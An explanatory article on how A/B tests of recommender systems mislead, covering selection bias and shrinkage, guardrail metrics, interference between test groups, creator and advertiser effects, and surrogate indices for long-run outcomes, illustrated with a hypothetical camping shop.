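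The benchmark fixed each task's metric in advance, so it did not test whether agents can find a better proxy for user value. It did show that better ideas help, since one combination's scores rose by a further 14% on average when Tian and colleagues gave it a library of ideas from research papers and winning competition entries. On a task that combined search and recommendation, five of the seven combinations finished with lower scores than the original model. Tian and colleagues suggest that generic tuning may have fitted the validation data too closely.

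### Replications, shrinkage and holdout groups

Repeating a winning test on new users gives an estimate without the selection bias of the first, as long as the team reports the second result whatever it shows. Replication also removes most false wins. A hundred useless changes would produce an average of 2.5 false wins in the first round, but only about 0.06 would win again. However, each replication needs as many users as the first test, and with 80% power in each round, a real gain of 0.05% would have only a 64% chance of passing both.

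Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, call large-scale replication "prohibitively expensive" and correct the estimates instead. The simplest correction multiplies every result by the same share, such as the 0.64 above. This works well if true effects follow a normal distribution but shrinks rare large successes far too much. On a second YouTube page, for example, one of the agents' changes raised the surface-level metric by 1.10%. Mudd and colleagues' method therefore shrinks large results less:

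$$\text{corrected effect} = \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\,\hat\theta, \qquad v = \frac{\hat\theta^2 + \tau}{4}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the measured effect, $\sigma$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is the variance of true effects, which the company estimates from past experiments. With the same illustrative numbers as before, a measured gain of 0.05% shrinks to 0.038%. A gain of 0.20% shrinks only to 0.196%, while the simple correction would shrink it to 0.128%.

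The method was tested on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with the repeat results, the original estimates had an average error of 1.28 thousandths. The simple correction reduced this to 1.12, and the new method reduced it to 1.01. The repeat results are also noisy, so even a perfect correction would leave some error.

This kind of shrinkage assumes that each test is of a different change. Mudd and colleagues warn that if a team tests one change several times and keeps only the successful results, the estimate needs a further adjustment. Agents that keep refining one idea may come close to doing this. A similar problem arises if a team uses both clicks and revenue to choose a launch, then corrects only the revenue estimate. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, the simple correction shrank estimates too much when the two effects were strongly correlated. The new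 method had less bias, but its intervals were too wide.

A holdout group, which keeps the old system while everyone else receives each launch, can check the total gain from a series of launches. Suppose a team makes 20 launches with measured gains of 0.05% each, or 1% altogether, but the true total is 0.64%. A holdout of five million users would measure the total with a standard error of about 0.045%, well below the gap of 0.36 percentage points. It would not show which launches had gained less than their tests measured.

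### Guardrail metrics and human review

A *guardrail metric* is one that a new version must not make worse, such as page speed or complaints. YouTube's online agent has limits on such metrics in its instructions. Jiang and colleagues build them into the score that their agent uses to compare versions:

$$U = \sum_j w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta_j \;-\; \lambda \sum_k w_k \max(0,\, -\rho_k\,\Delta_k)$$

The first sum rewards gains in the main metrics, and the second penalises losses in the guardrails. Each measured change $\Delta$ has an importance weight $w$ and a confidence weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. Discounting uncertain gains is cautious, but the formula also discounts uncertain losses, so it can understate harm to the guardrails. In the first test, sales through live streams fell by 1.2%, with an interval from −2.6% to 0.1%. With a confidence weight of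 0.3, that would count as a loss of less than 0.4%.

Jiang and colleagues report that the fifth version improved every guardrail metric, but all four intervals include zero. For live-stream sales, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.1%. If the true loss were 1%, a test with that precision would detect it only about 35% of the time. The company could instead require the whole interval to lie above the largest loss it will accept, but it would then need bigger tests or reject more good changes.

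More guardrails produce more false alarms. With 20 independent metrics, a harmless change has a 40% chance of a statistically significant fall in at least one. AgentX therefore combines several business goals into one score. Severe losses block a launch, while moderate ones go to human reviewers, who can approve the change if its benefits are large enough. This avoids discarding good changes because of noise, but the company has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

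At YouTube, human reviewers examine the metrics before launch. In Jiang and colleagues' system, experts can stop a change that threatens the system but do not judge whether it is beneficial. Reviewers can reject a change that looks manipulative even if its metrics are good. But when agents propose a hundred changes a week, including small adjustments to a formula, reviewers may find it hard to tell from the code what users will experience.

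### Harm that no metric records

Suppose the camping shop's agents find that recommending light summer sleeping bags in October raises sales. The bags look like a bargain, but some customers spend a cold night in one. They blame the weather, keep the bag and never complain. Because the A/B test assigned customers at random, comparing how well the two groups slept would reveal the harm, but the shop has no data on their sleep.

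Repeated testing can make such harm more common. Suppose changes to the recommender raise sales partly by matching products to customers better and partly by misleading customers, and the two effects vary equally and independently across changes. Among the changes with the largest true gains in sales, about half of the gain will come from misleading customers. Replication would confirm those gains, because the extra sales are real. Shrinkage would correct the estimates of their size, and a holdout group would show that the shop earns more with the changes.

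Guardrails can catch the problem only if someone has thought of it and the shop can measure it. Returns, complaints and the other usual metrics would miss these customers. The shop would have to collect new data, for instance by asking a random sample of customers from both groups after their trips whether they were glad they had bought the bag.

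## How test groups and feedback loops distort A/B results

An A/B test on 5% of users measures how a new recommender performs while the old one still serves everyone else. The old recommender's choices continue to determine most of the training data, which items become popular, and what creators find worth making. A launch would change all three. The test can therefore misestimate the effect of a launch, and collecting more data under the same conditions would reduce random error but not this bias.

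### The launch effect and the measured effect

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define this error formally. Let $\pi_0$ be the old policy, $\pi_1$ the new one, and $\rho$ the share of users who get the new one during the test. $\mathcal{D}(\pi)$ is the mix of users, items and situations that eventually arises when everyone gets policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{D}_\rho$ is the mix during the test. The launch effect, the measured effect and the bias are

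$$\tau^* = E_{\mathcal{D}(\pi_1)}[Y(\pi_1)] - E_{\mathcal{D}(\pi_0)}[Y(\pi_0)]$$

$$\tau(\rho) = E_{\mathcal{D}_\rho}[Y(\pi_1)] - E_{\mathcal{D}_\rho}[Y(\pi_0)], \qquad \text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau(\rho) - \tau^*$$

Suppose the camping shop's average spending per customer is as follows:

| | Everyone has the old recommender | During a 5% test | Everyone has the new recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | €10.00 | €10.02 | |
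| New recommender | | €10.20 | €10.50 |

The test measures a gain of €0.18, but the launch brings €0.50, so the test has a bias of −€0.32. Of this, €0.30 arises because the new recommender has not yet reached its full performance during the test, and €0.02 because the control group already benefits slightly from it.

Zheng and Zhao expect the bias to favour the old system in most tests, because the old system is still working in the conditions it created. But their definition also allows for bias towards the new recommender, which would occur if it did better during the test than it would after launch.

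Both researchers work at the gaming platform Roblox and describe two cases there. In the first, Roblox redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed and launched them in two phases to different groups of users. A/B tests before the launches showed no significant effect on the main metrics, but analyses afterwards showed gains both times. Creators may have changed their thumbnails to suit the new format, and content that looked good in it may have gained exposure, which brought more engagement and then more exposure. In the second case, changes to the ranking objective and the training loss produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

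Zheng and Zhao publish no effect sizes. Their post-launch comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised test, because a school holiday or another launch in the same weeks could have raised the same metrics. The thumbnail tests may have been too small to detect a gain that was already there. Small test size is a less likely explanation for the ranking changes, since the winner's curse would normally make gains look smaller after launch. But both cases were chosen to illustrate the bias, so they don't show how common it is.

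### Training on each other's data

Companies often keep retraining both recommenders during a test, using the responses of all users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". In their model, $\gamma_{ab}$ is how much users of algorithm $a$ gain from data that algorithm $b$ generates, where 0 is the old algorithm and 1 the new one. The strength of the links between users with similar tastes is $w$. In a 50/50 test,

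$$\text{Bias} \approx \frac{w}{2}\left(\gamma_{00} + \gamma_{10} - \gamma_{01} - \gamma_{11}\right)$$

Suppose the new algorithm tries more unfamiliar items, so its data are worth 3 units to either algorithm, while the old algorithm's data are worth 1. With $w = 1$, the bias is ½(1 + 1 − 3 − 3) = −2. The test misses the entire two-unit benefit that better data would bring after launch, because both groups train on the same mixture. If the old algorithm explored more instead, the bias would be +2, and the test result would not include the loss from giving up its data.

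Brennan and colleagues looked for this effect in a recommender used by millions of people. The test assigned each country to either the existing version or a new one that promoted recently published content. In control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries. The shared system had apparently learned from treated countries' data which new items were good. The evidence is a correlation based on comparisons before and during the test, so countries with similar tastes may also have followed the same trends for other reasons.

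Few studies follow a recommender through repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 records on reducing bias in systems that learn from responses to their own output. Only 24 studies tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or in a live A/B test.

### When the worse algorithm wins

A team may not mind if a test misstates the size of a gain, as long as it picks the better system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyzes when a test does pick the better system. A bandit algorithm learns which of several options is best by trying them and observing the results. At each step of the paper's model, two users arrive, and each of the two algorithms being compared serves one of them. Both algorithms base their choices on all the results so far, including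 each other's. The measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

A greedy algorithm always chooses the option with the best average so far. On its own, it sometimes settles on the wrong option after a few unlucky results, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When an A/B test lets it share data with an algorithm that explores, the other algorithm's trials on other users correct its mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do worse after launch without the shared data.

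Suppose the camping shop divides its customers into thousands of groups and chooses between two sleeping bags for each group. In every group, 80% of customers would rate one bag as good and 20% would rate the other as good, but the shop does not know which bag is more popular. The greedy algorithm shows each bag once, then always shows the one with the higher average rating, choosing at random if they tie.

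In 4% of groups (0.2 × 0.2), the better bag gets a bad first rating and the worse bag a good one. The better bag's average is then zero, so the greedy algorithm never shows it again. In another 16% of groups, both first ratings are bad, and a fifth of these groups also end up with the worse bag. The greedy algorithm therefore ends up showing the worse bag in about 7% of groups.

The next table compares it with two algorithms that show a random bag to a fixed share of customers and the better-rated bag to the rest. The figures are long-run averages.

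| Algorithm | Good ratings if everyone gets it | Good ratings when tested against the 5% explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| Random bag for 5% of customers | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Random bag for 20% of customers | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The greedy algorithm wins its test by 1.5 points, but launching it would lower good ratings by 2.8 points. Li and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations with these two success rates.

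The test gives the right result for the 20% explorer, which does badly even with shared data because it shows too many customers a random bag. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for two common families of exploring algorithms. The test still picks the better algorithm when the worse one explores too much, but it picks the wrong one when the worse one explores too little. In their simulations of one family, a single test on shared data was more reliable than separate runs, probably because both algorithms had the same lucky or unlucky early results.

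They also propose a warning rule for staged rollouts. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the winner may depend on the other algorithm's exploration. The warning can come late. In the sleeping-bag example, the long-run average would rise from 78.5% towards 80% as the greedy algorithm's share grew, then drop to 75.7% once exploration stopped.

### Creators who respond only to a launch

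Suppose a new ranking would give camping tutorials 40% more views. In a test on 5% of users, a creator with 1,000 views a day gains about 20, which she probably won't notice. After launch she gains 400 and has a good reason to make more tutorials. If a ranking rewards replies instead, creators won't change their videos for 20 extra views during the test, but some will start arguments to gain 400 after launch.

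The bias can therefore run either way. With illustrative effects on retention:

| Change to the ranking | Effect in the 5% test | Effect after creators adapt | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on tutorials watched to the end | +0.1% | +0.5% | −0.4 points |
| More weight on replies | +0.3% | −0.2% | +0.5 points |

A team that relied only on the test would prefer the harmful change. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) points out that A/B tests can detect changes in user satisfaction before a launch, but creators respond later. Platforms then have to filter and moderate any junk content.

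There is little evidence from live tests of creators adapting during the test. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week trial of a recommender meant to encourage content for niche audiences. The number of active creators with more than 1,000 followers changed by −0.2% in the first week, 0.24% in the second and 0.48% in the third, so a one-week test would have recorded a loss. However, the rise over three weeks could be due to chance, and the trial may have been too short for most creators to respond.

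The evidence on gameable rankings comes from simulation. In *CHASE* (2026), one language model ranked documents, another repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. The ranking model never changed, but the features it rewarded became less related to quality as the rewriting went on. The size of this decline varied considerably across the six subject areas. A test that ended before the rewriting began would not have detected it.

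### Users who influence each other or appear twice

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, study features that help people share content. Suppose each view of a camping video leads to 0.20 further views by friends, who can then share it too, and a new sharing button raises this to 0.25. For every 100 people who find the video on their own, sharing brings 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 25 views with the old button and 33.3 with the new one, so the launch effect is 8.3 views.

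In a 50/50 test, a treated user's friends may be in either group. If friendships are unrelated to the assignment, both groups receive about 29 shared views per 100, so comparing them shows no effect. The shop could instead count the views that each group's sharing directly causes, which gives 32.3 and 25.8. The difference of 6.5 is still too small because it includes only part of the later rounds.

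Cheng and colleagues correct for the later rounds using logs that link each shared view to the person who sent it. A large social network has adopted the method. Their proof that it gives the right answer in large samples assumes that sharing spreads fairly uniformly, which may not hold if a few people do most of the sharing. Zheng and Zhao describe a related problem in multiplayer games, where a small treatment group may not have enough people online at once for a new feature to work properly.

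One person can also end up in both groups. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) describes how this happens when a company identifies people by browser cookies or devices. A customer who deletes her cookies or uses two devices looks like two people. She might see the new recommendations on her phone and buy the tent on her laptop, where she is in the control group.

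*The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (2020) shows that if every device has the same chance of treatment, the raw estimate equals the true effect divided by the number of records per person. With two records each, a true gain of €0.20 would look like €0.10. If the chances differ between devices or sites, the bias can go in either direction. Assigning customers by account avoids much of the problem, but only for those who log in.

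### Separating data, users and creators

The most direct remedy for symbiosis bias is to train each version only on its own group's data. In the earlier example with a bias of −2, this reduces the bias to −1. Some bias remains because each algorithm learns from only half the users, so the test still understates the benefit of better data. The problem is worse in a 5% test, where the new model would have 5% of the data and the old one 95%. The team can add a control group of equal size whose model also trains on 5% of the data, but then it compares two weakened models. The team also has to store and update separate versions of every model trained on user data and every statistic computed from it.

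Assigning whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one version keeps most of the shared learning within that version. Bias then comes only from links between clusters. The main drawback is lower precision, because a test on 40 countries has 40 randomised units, however many people live in them. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that clusters removed less bias than separate training data did, but did not create a new bias by depriving the models of data.

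Companies that want to measure effects on creators often randomise creators instead of users, but creators compete for the same viewers. Suppose a new algorithm adds ten points to every treated video's score. In a test, treated videos displace untreated ones and appear to benefit. After launch, every video has ten extra points and the ranking is unchanged.

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, measured this problem on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service. They divided viewers and creators into three separate markets for eight days, with about a million videos in all. They used only the new algorithm for promoted videos in one market and only the old one in another, and ran an ordinary creator-side test in the third.

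In the ordinary test, treated videos made up half the total but received 56% of the views, or 27% more views per video than untreated videos, although the number of promoted slots was fixed. The new algorithm also reached different kinds of viewers. On one of three engagement measures, the ordinary test showed a significant gain while the comparison between separate markets showed a significant loss, so Weixin would have launched an algorithm that made this measure worse based on the ordinary test.

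Separate markets prevent this, but they give each viewer fewer videos to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Snap by giving every group the same recommender and varying only the share of creators whose new content its viewers could see. Viewers limited to 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new content and finished 19.0% fewer stories than viewers with access to 70%. In a smaller market, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but tests of creator policies usually focus on new content.

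If both groups have equally small catalogues, most of the loss from having fewer creators cancels out of the comparison. But the test still measures the new policy on a service with fewer creators than the one it will launch on. Shen and colleagues model the loss as $1 - p^{1/\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of creators that each group keeps and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to the data. To keep the loss of viewing time below 5%, each group would need 47% of all creators and viewers, so Snap could run only one such test at a time. To keep the loss of completed stories below 5%, each group would need 62%, which is impossible with two groups.

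Interleaving is a less resource-intensive way to run creator-side tests. In *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023), the platform ranks items with both algorithms and merges the lists so that neither group gains an unfair advantage in position. A social network uses this alongside ordinary tests on viewers. The platform has to produce two rankings for each request, and Brennan and colleagues point out that it does not work for systems that show only one item at a time.

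### Staged rollouts

A team can also increase the new version's share of users in stages. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a 50/50 stage and checking whether the measured effect grows with the share. This needs little new engineering, but more users get an unproven version, and the stages take place at different times. If the effect is 0.1% with 5% of users in November and 0.3% with 50% in December, the difference might be due to Christmas.

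After launch, a holdout group allows a randomised comparison when almost all users have the new recommender. The old recommender is now the one working in unfamiliar conditions. It may benefit from data the new one collected, or suffer because creators have stopped making content that suits it.

A *switchback* test gives everyone one version for one period and the other for the next, so the versions never compete directly. But a customer who sees a tent under one version may buy it under the other, and training data from one period also carry over to the next.

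In *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) compare six designs by their worst-case score for bias, precision and cost. They added simulated interference to samples of public data. By this score, the best design was ordinary user randomisation for advertising data from Criteo, cluster randomisation for a video recommendation dataset and switchbacks for a fashion recommendation dataset. The choice depends on weights that the team sets in advance, and on whether its list of possible kinds of interference includes the real one.

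### Advertising auctions

Advertisers' budgets also link test groups. Suppose a tent maker has €100 a day to spend on the camping shop's site. A new recommender shows the tent maker's advertisements sooner and earns €70 from treated users, which leaves €30 for the control group. The new version earns more than twice as much in the test, but after launch the tent maker will still spend €100 a day.

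*Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (2026) uses a design that splits each advertiser's budget between the groups in proportion to how many users each has. In the example, each group would have €50 and neither could spend the other's money. The design takes extra engineering. Shekhar and Howard rate operating costs on a scale from 0 to 1, with ordinary user randomisation at 0.10 and budget splits and other complex designs between 0.70 and 0.90.

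If the change applies to advertisers rather than users, the platform can assign close competitors to the same group. *LACRM* (2026) uses data and a language model to infer which advertisers compete, then randomly assigns clusters of close rivals to test groups. Its live tests lasted 14 days after a one-week baseline, and both groups received the same total promotional credits, so a larger subsidy could not explain the result. The clusters reduce interference only to the extent that the method correctly identifies which advertisers compete.

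Shared training data cause a particular problem in auctions, because a company records a user's response only when it wins the auction. A new model trained on the old one's records therefore learns from advertisements it might not have chosen, at prices it might not have bid. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between using all the old model's records and using none. The new model learns from a record only if that model would have ranked the same advertisement highly enough and bid nearly as much or more.

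The researchers compared each version with a reference model trained only on records from a period when it had served all the traffic. The best version is the one closest to this reference, even if another has a higher click rate. The live trial took place at Dable, an advertising company in Seoul. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Old model's records kept | Simulation: distance from the reference | Live trial: cost per click (local currency) |
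|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 19.6 (13.3 to 32.2) |
| All | 6.6 | 9.7 (6.0 to 20.1) |
| None | 0.8 | 10.7 (7.1 to 16.6) |
| Same advertisement | 0.5 | Not tested |
| Old bid no higher than the new one | 6.8 | 20.0 (12.2 to 34.6) |
| Moderate limits on both | 2.9 | 24.9 (10.8 to 131.5) |

In the simulation, keeping only records with the same advertisement worked best, and filtering on bids did no better than keeping every record. In the live trial, however, the bid filter came closest to the reference. Oh et al. attribute the simulation's result to the two models disagreeing about advertisements far more often than about bids, and they recommend that each company search for its own settings. The live trial covered one advertiser on one exchange for three days, and its intervals overlap so much that the order of the methods could be due to chance.

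## Judging long-run effects from short tests

Even a test free of interference measures effects only while it runs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this problem. Tests on these platforms typically last three days to three months. All the participants agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, which would take too long to measure directly. Most companies therefore run a short test and extrapolate from the results.

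### How effects change after the first weeks

Some gains fade as the novelty wears off. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers on an app's icon, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The early result overstated the lasting benefit almost threefold.

Users can also tire of a repetitive feed. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest found that showing people content similar to their past searches can raise engagement at first, but the effect soon turns negative. Repetition also makes it harder to tell what users want, which makes the feed less engaging over time. The article gives no weekly figures, so it is unclear whether a two-week test would catch the reversal.

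Distrust builds up more slowly. Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users worked harder at rewording their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In a short test that counted searches, the first stage could have looked like a success. Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it began sending only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

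People who lose interest in a service may take months to leave it. Workshop participants said that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows smoothly from zero and closes half the remaining gap every 30 days, its size on day $t$ is

$$\text{effect}(t) = L\left(1 - 2^{-t/30}\right)$$

where $L$ is the eventual effect. Only 15% of it has appeared by day 7, 28% by day 14 and 77% by day 63. Subscriptions add a delay of their own, because a two-week test covers fewer than half of the renewal dates in a monthly cycle.

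Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. This criterion could miss reversals, since many estimates of long-run effects are too noisy to be significant. But participants also thought that published work exaggerates how often signs reverse, because reversals make interesting papers.

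The known reversals come mainly from changes to content quality or relevance, games that push players to spend more until they leave, and some pricing tests. Recommender teams often change quality and relevance signals, so a low average reversal rate across all tests is less reassuring for them.

### The surrogate index

A *surrogate index* is a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run metrics, which analysts use to estimate a treatment's long-run effect. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) developed the method for cases such as job training, where the outcome of interest may be earnings many years later. They found that analysts of a Californian training programme could have used employment in the first six quarters in place of nine years of results, with standard errors 35% smaller.

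Suppose the camping shop wants to know how a new recommender will affect the number of days customers use its app over the next 90 days. It has two weeks of test data.

1. It takes customers from last year, whose 90-day outcomes it already knows, and fits a model $\hat f$ that predicts those outcomes from two weeks of behaviour $S$ and from what it knew about each customer beforehand, $X$.
2. It uses the model to predict the 90-day outcome of every customer in the current test.
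3. It subtracts the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in T}\hat f(S_i, X_i) - \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i \in C}\hat f(S_i, X_i)$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this estimate. Nothing may influence both the assignment to groups and the outcomes, which randomisation takes care of. The relation between short-run behaviour and the long-run outcome must be the same for last year's customers as for those in the test. And the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome $Y$ once we know $S$ and $X$. This last condition is *surrogacy*. If $A$ is the group a customer is in,

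$$A \perp Y \mid S, X$$

This method assumes that the new recommender affects the 90-day outcome only through the metrics in the model. That assumption is doubtful when the change is permanent, because the new recommender keeps influencing customers after the two-week test ends.

### When the index gets the sign wrong

Suppose the shop's index uses a single metric, weekly sessions, and each extra session predicts two more active days in 90. The shop tests clickbait headlines, which add half a session a week, so the index predicts a gain of one active day. But the headlines also reduce active days by 1.5 because customers stop trusting the app, and sessions in the first two weeks do not reflect this loss.

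| Path from headlines to active days | Effect over 90 days | Included in the index? |
|---|---|---|
| Half a session more each week | +1.0 day | Yes |
| Lost trust | −1.5 days | No |
| Total | −0.5 days | |

The shop would launch a change that drives customers away. To avoid this, the shop could add a metric for early signs of distrust, such as how often people close an article within seconds. The metric would help only if, in last year's data, such exits had predicted that activity would fall and roughly by how much.

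An index can fail even when a change affects the long-run outcome only through the index's metrics. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may influence both short-run and long-run behaviour. Customers with more free time, for example, open the app more often both now and in three months. Suppose the index predicts two more active days for each extra session, but the session causes only half a day and differences in free time account for the rest. Even a harmless change that added half a session would then appear to add one active day when it really added a quarter of a day.

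Confidence intervals don't reflect either problem. Suppose the shop measures the extra half session with a standard error of 0.05. If it treats the two days per session as exact, the index has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2 days. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that studies usually calculate the interval this way, although the model's coefficients are also estimates. If the coefficient has a standard error of 0.3, the interval widens to between about 0.65 and 1.35 days. The clickbait's true effect, −0.5 days, is still far outside this wider interval.

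A test that enrols customers over several months allows a partial correction. The 90-day outcomes of the earliest customers are known while later ones are still in the test, so the shop can compare the index with reality for that early group $\mathcal{L}$ and add the difference to its estimate for everyone:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\text{all}} + \left(\hat\tau_{Y}^{\mathcal{L}} - \hat\tau_{\hat Y}^{\mathcal{L}}\right)$$

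Here $\hat Y$ marks effects on the predicted outcome, and $Y$ marks effects on the real one. In the clickbait case, the correction is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 days, which lowers the estimate from 1 day to the true −0.5. But the shop has to wait 90 days for the first outcomes, and a small early group makes the correction noisy.

The index can also work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, index estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers by the index also beat targeting them by revenue from the first one to six months, an approach that did not detectably improve on existing practice. Index targeting did about as well as targeting by the real 18-month outcome, though Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had low statistical power.

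### Netflix's 200 tests

The best-known check on a large set of experiments comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 treatment groups from tests of personalisation algorithms. They asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. Their index was an *autosurrogate*, which predicts a long-run metric from earlier values of that same metric:

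$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \hat\beta_t\, Y_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the metric for member $i$ on day $t$, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the predicted daily average over 63 days. The weights $\hat\beta_t$ were fitted either to the same members' behaviour before the test or to data from a similar test.

The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Netflix would have launched a change if it had a significant positive effect over 63 days. Using the index instead, Netflix would have launched 65% of these winners (the index's recall), and 79% of its launches would have been winners (the index's precision). None of these launches would have had a significant negative effect over 63 days.

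Agreement can be this high while a third of the winners go missing because most changes are not winners. Suppose 80 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch by the 63-day rule. With Netflix's precision and recall, the results would look like this:

| | Winner over 63 days | Not a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Index says launch | 52 | 14 |
| Index says do not launch | 28 | 906 |

The two rules agree on 958 of the 1,000 changes. But a rule that never launched anything would agree on 920.

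The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the index results were not significant, which means the methods could agree at most 92.5% of the time. Precision and recall matter more for launch decisions than the agreement rate does.

Two-week tests may be worthwhile even though they miss a third of the winners. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up the loss, while the shorter tests could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many. This assumes that the team has enough good ideas for the extra tests and that gains from separate launches can be added together.

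The comparison somewhat overstates how well the short test predicts, because the 63-day average includes the same 14 days that the index uses. Those days make up 22% of the outcome, so the index and the outcome share some random noise. Even 63 days may be too short. With the one-month half-life that the workshop participants described for social media, the average effect over the first 63 days would be 47% of the eventual effect. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. The Netflix study is therefore good evidence that two weeks of data can predict effects over two months for one kind of change, but much weaker evidence about effects over a year.

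Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that a simple autosurrogate is often hard to beat. Managers want to know why an index moved, which is hard to explain when the model has dozens of inputs. But autosurrogates work poorly for some outcomes. Few people buy a tent in any given fortnight, so the camping shop would learn more from signs of intent, such as comparing tents or reading reviews. A revenue autosurrogate can also mislead if a change earns money now by making the app less pleasant to use.

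### Learning a proxy from past experiments

A company can avoid some of the problems with hidden causes such as free time by learning from past experiments instead of from differences between users. It checks whether changes that raised a short-run metric also tended to raise the long-run one. Participants preferred this approach where possible. In a 21-month Pandora experiment, a range of methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates of long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

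Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked with 307 tests of a large recommender at Google. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the north star metric:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{corr}(\Delta^N, \Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1 + \Xi/\text{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

$\Delta^N$ and $\Delta^P$ are the true effects on the north star and the proxy, which vary from one experiment to the next. $\Xi$ is the variance of the sampling noise in the proxy's measured effect. This variance shrinks as the test grows, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

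Suppose the camping shop is choosing between clicks and orders as a proxy for yearly spending. In a test with 100,000 customers per group, the ratio of noise variance to variance in true effects is 0.25 for clicks and 8 for orders. With 16 times as many customers, both ratios fall by a factor of 16.

| Proxy | Correlation of true effects with yearly spending | Quality with 100,000 per group | Quality with 1.6 million per group |
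|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Orders | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Clicks are the better guide in the small test even though they have much less to do with yearly spending.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same trade-off among 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommender. They measured sensitivity by how often a metric moved significantly, and accuracy by how closely the short-run effect on it correlated with the long-run effect on the north star. More sensitive metrics tended to be less accurate. The short-run value of the north star itself was the most accurate and the least sensitive. The team then searched for weighted combinations of metrics that no other combination beat on both sensitivity and accuracy. Some of these were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction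 as it did.

Such a proxy is reliable only for changes like those in the archive. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team might notice that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. The proxy would rise, but for a reason absent from the earlier experiments. Many companies also have too few long experiments to learn from. A team needs at least as many long experiments as metrics in its index, and usually far more for a precise estimate.

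### Noise that makes a proxy look better than it is

Companies usually measure the proxy and the north star on the same people, which distorts the relation between them. Suppose the camping shop runs a hundred tests in which both groups get the same recommender. By chance, some treatment groups will contain more keen campers than their control groups, and keen campers click more and spend more. Across the hundred tests, the measured effects on clicks and spending will therefore be correlated, even though the true effects are zero.

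The covariance that a team observes across past tests is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat\tau^x, \hat\tau^y) = \Sigma_{12} + \Omega_{12}$$

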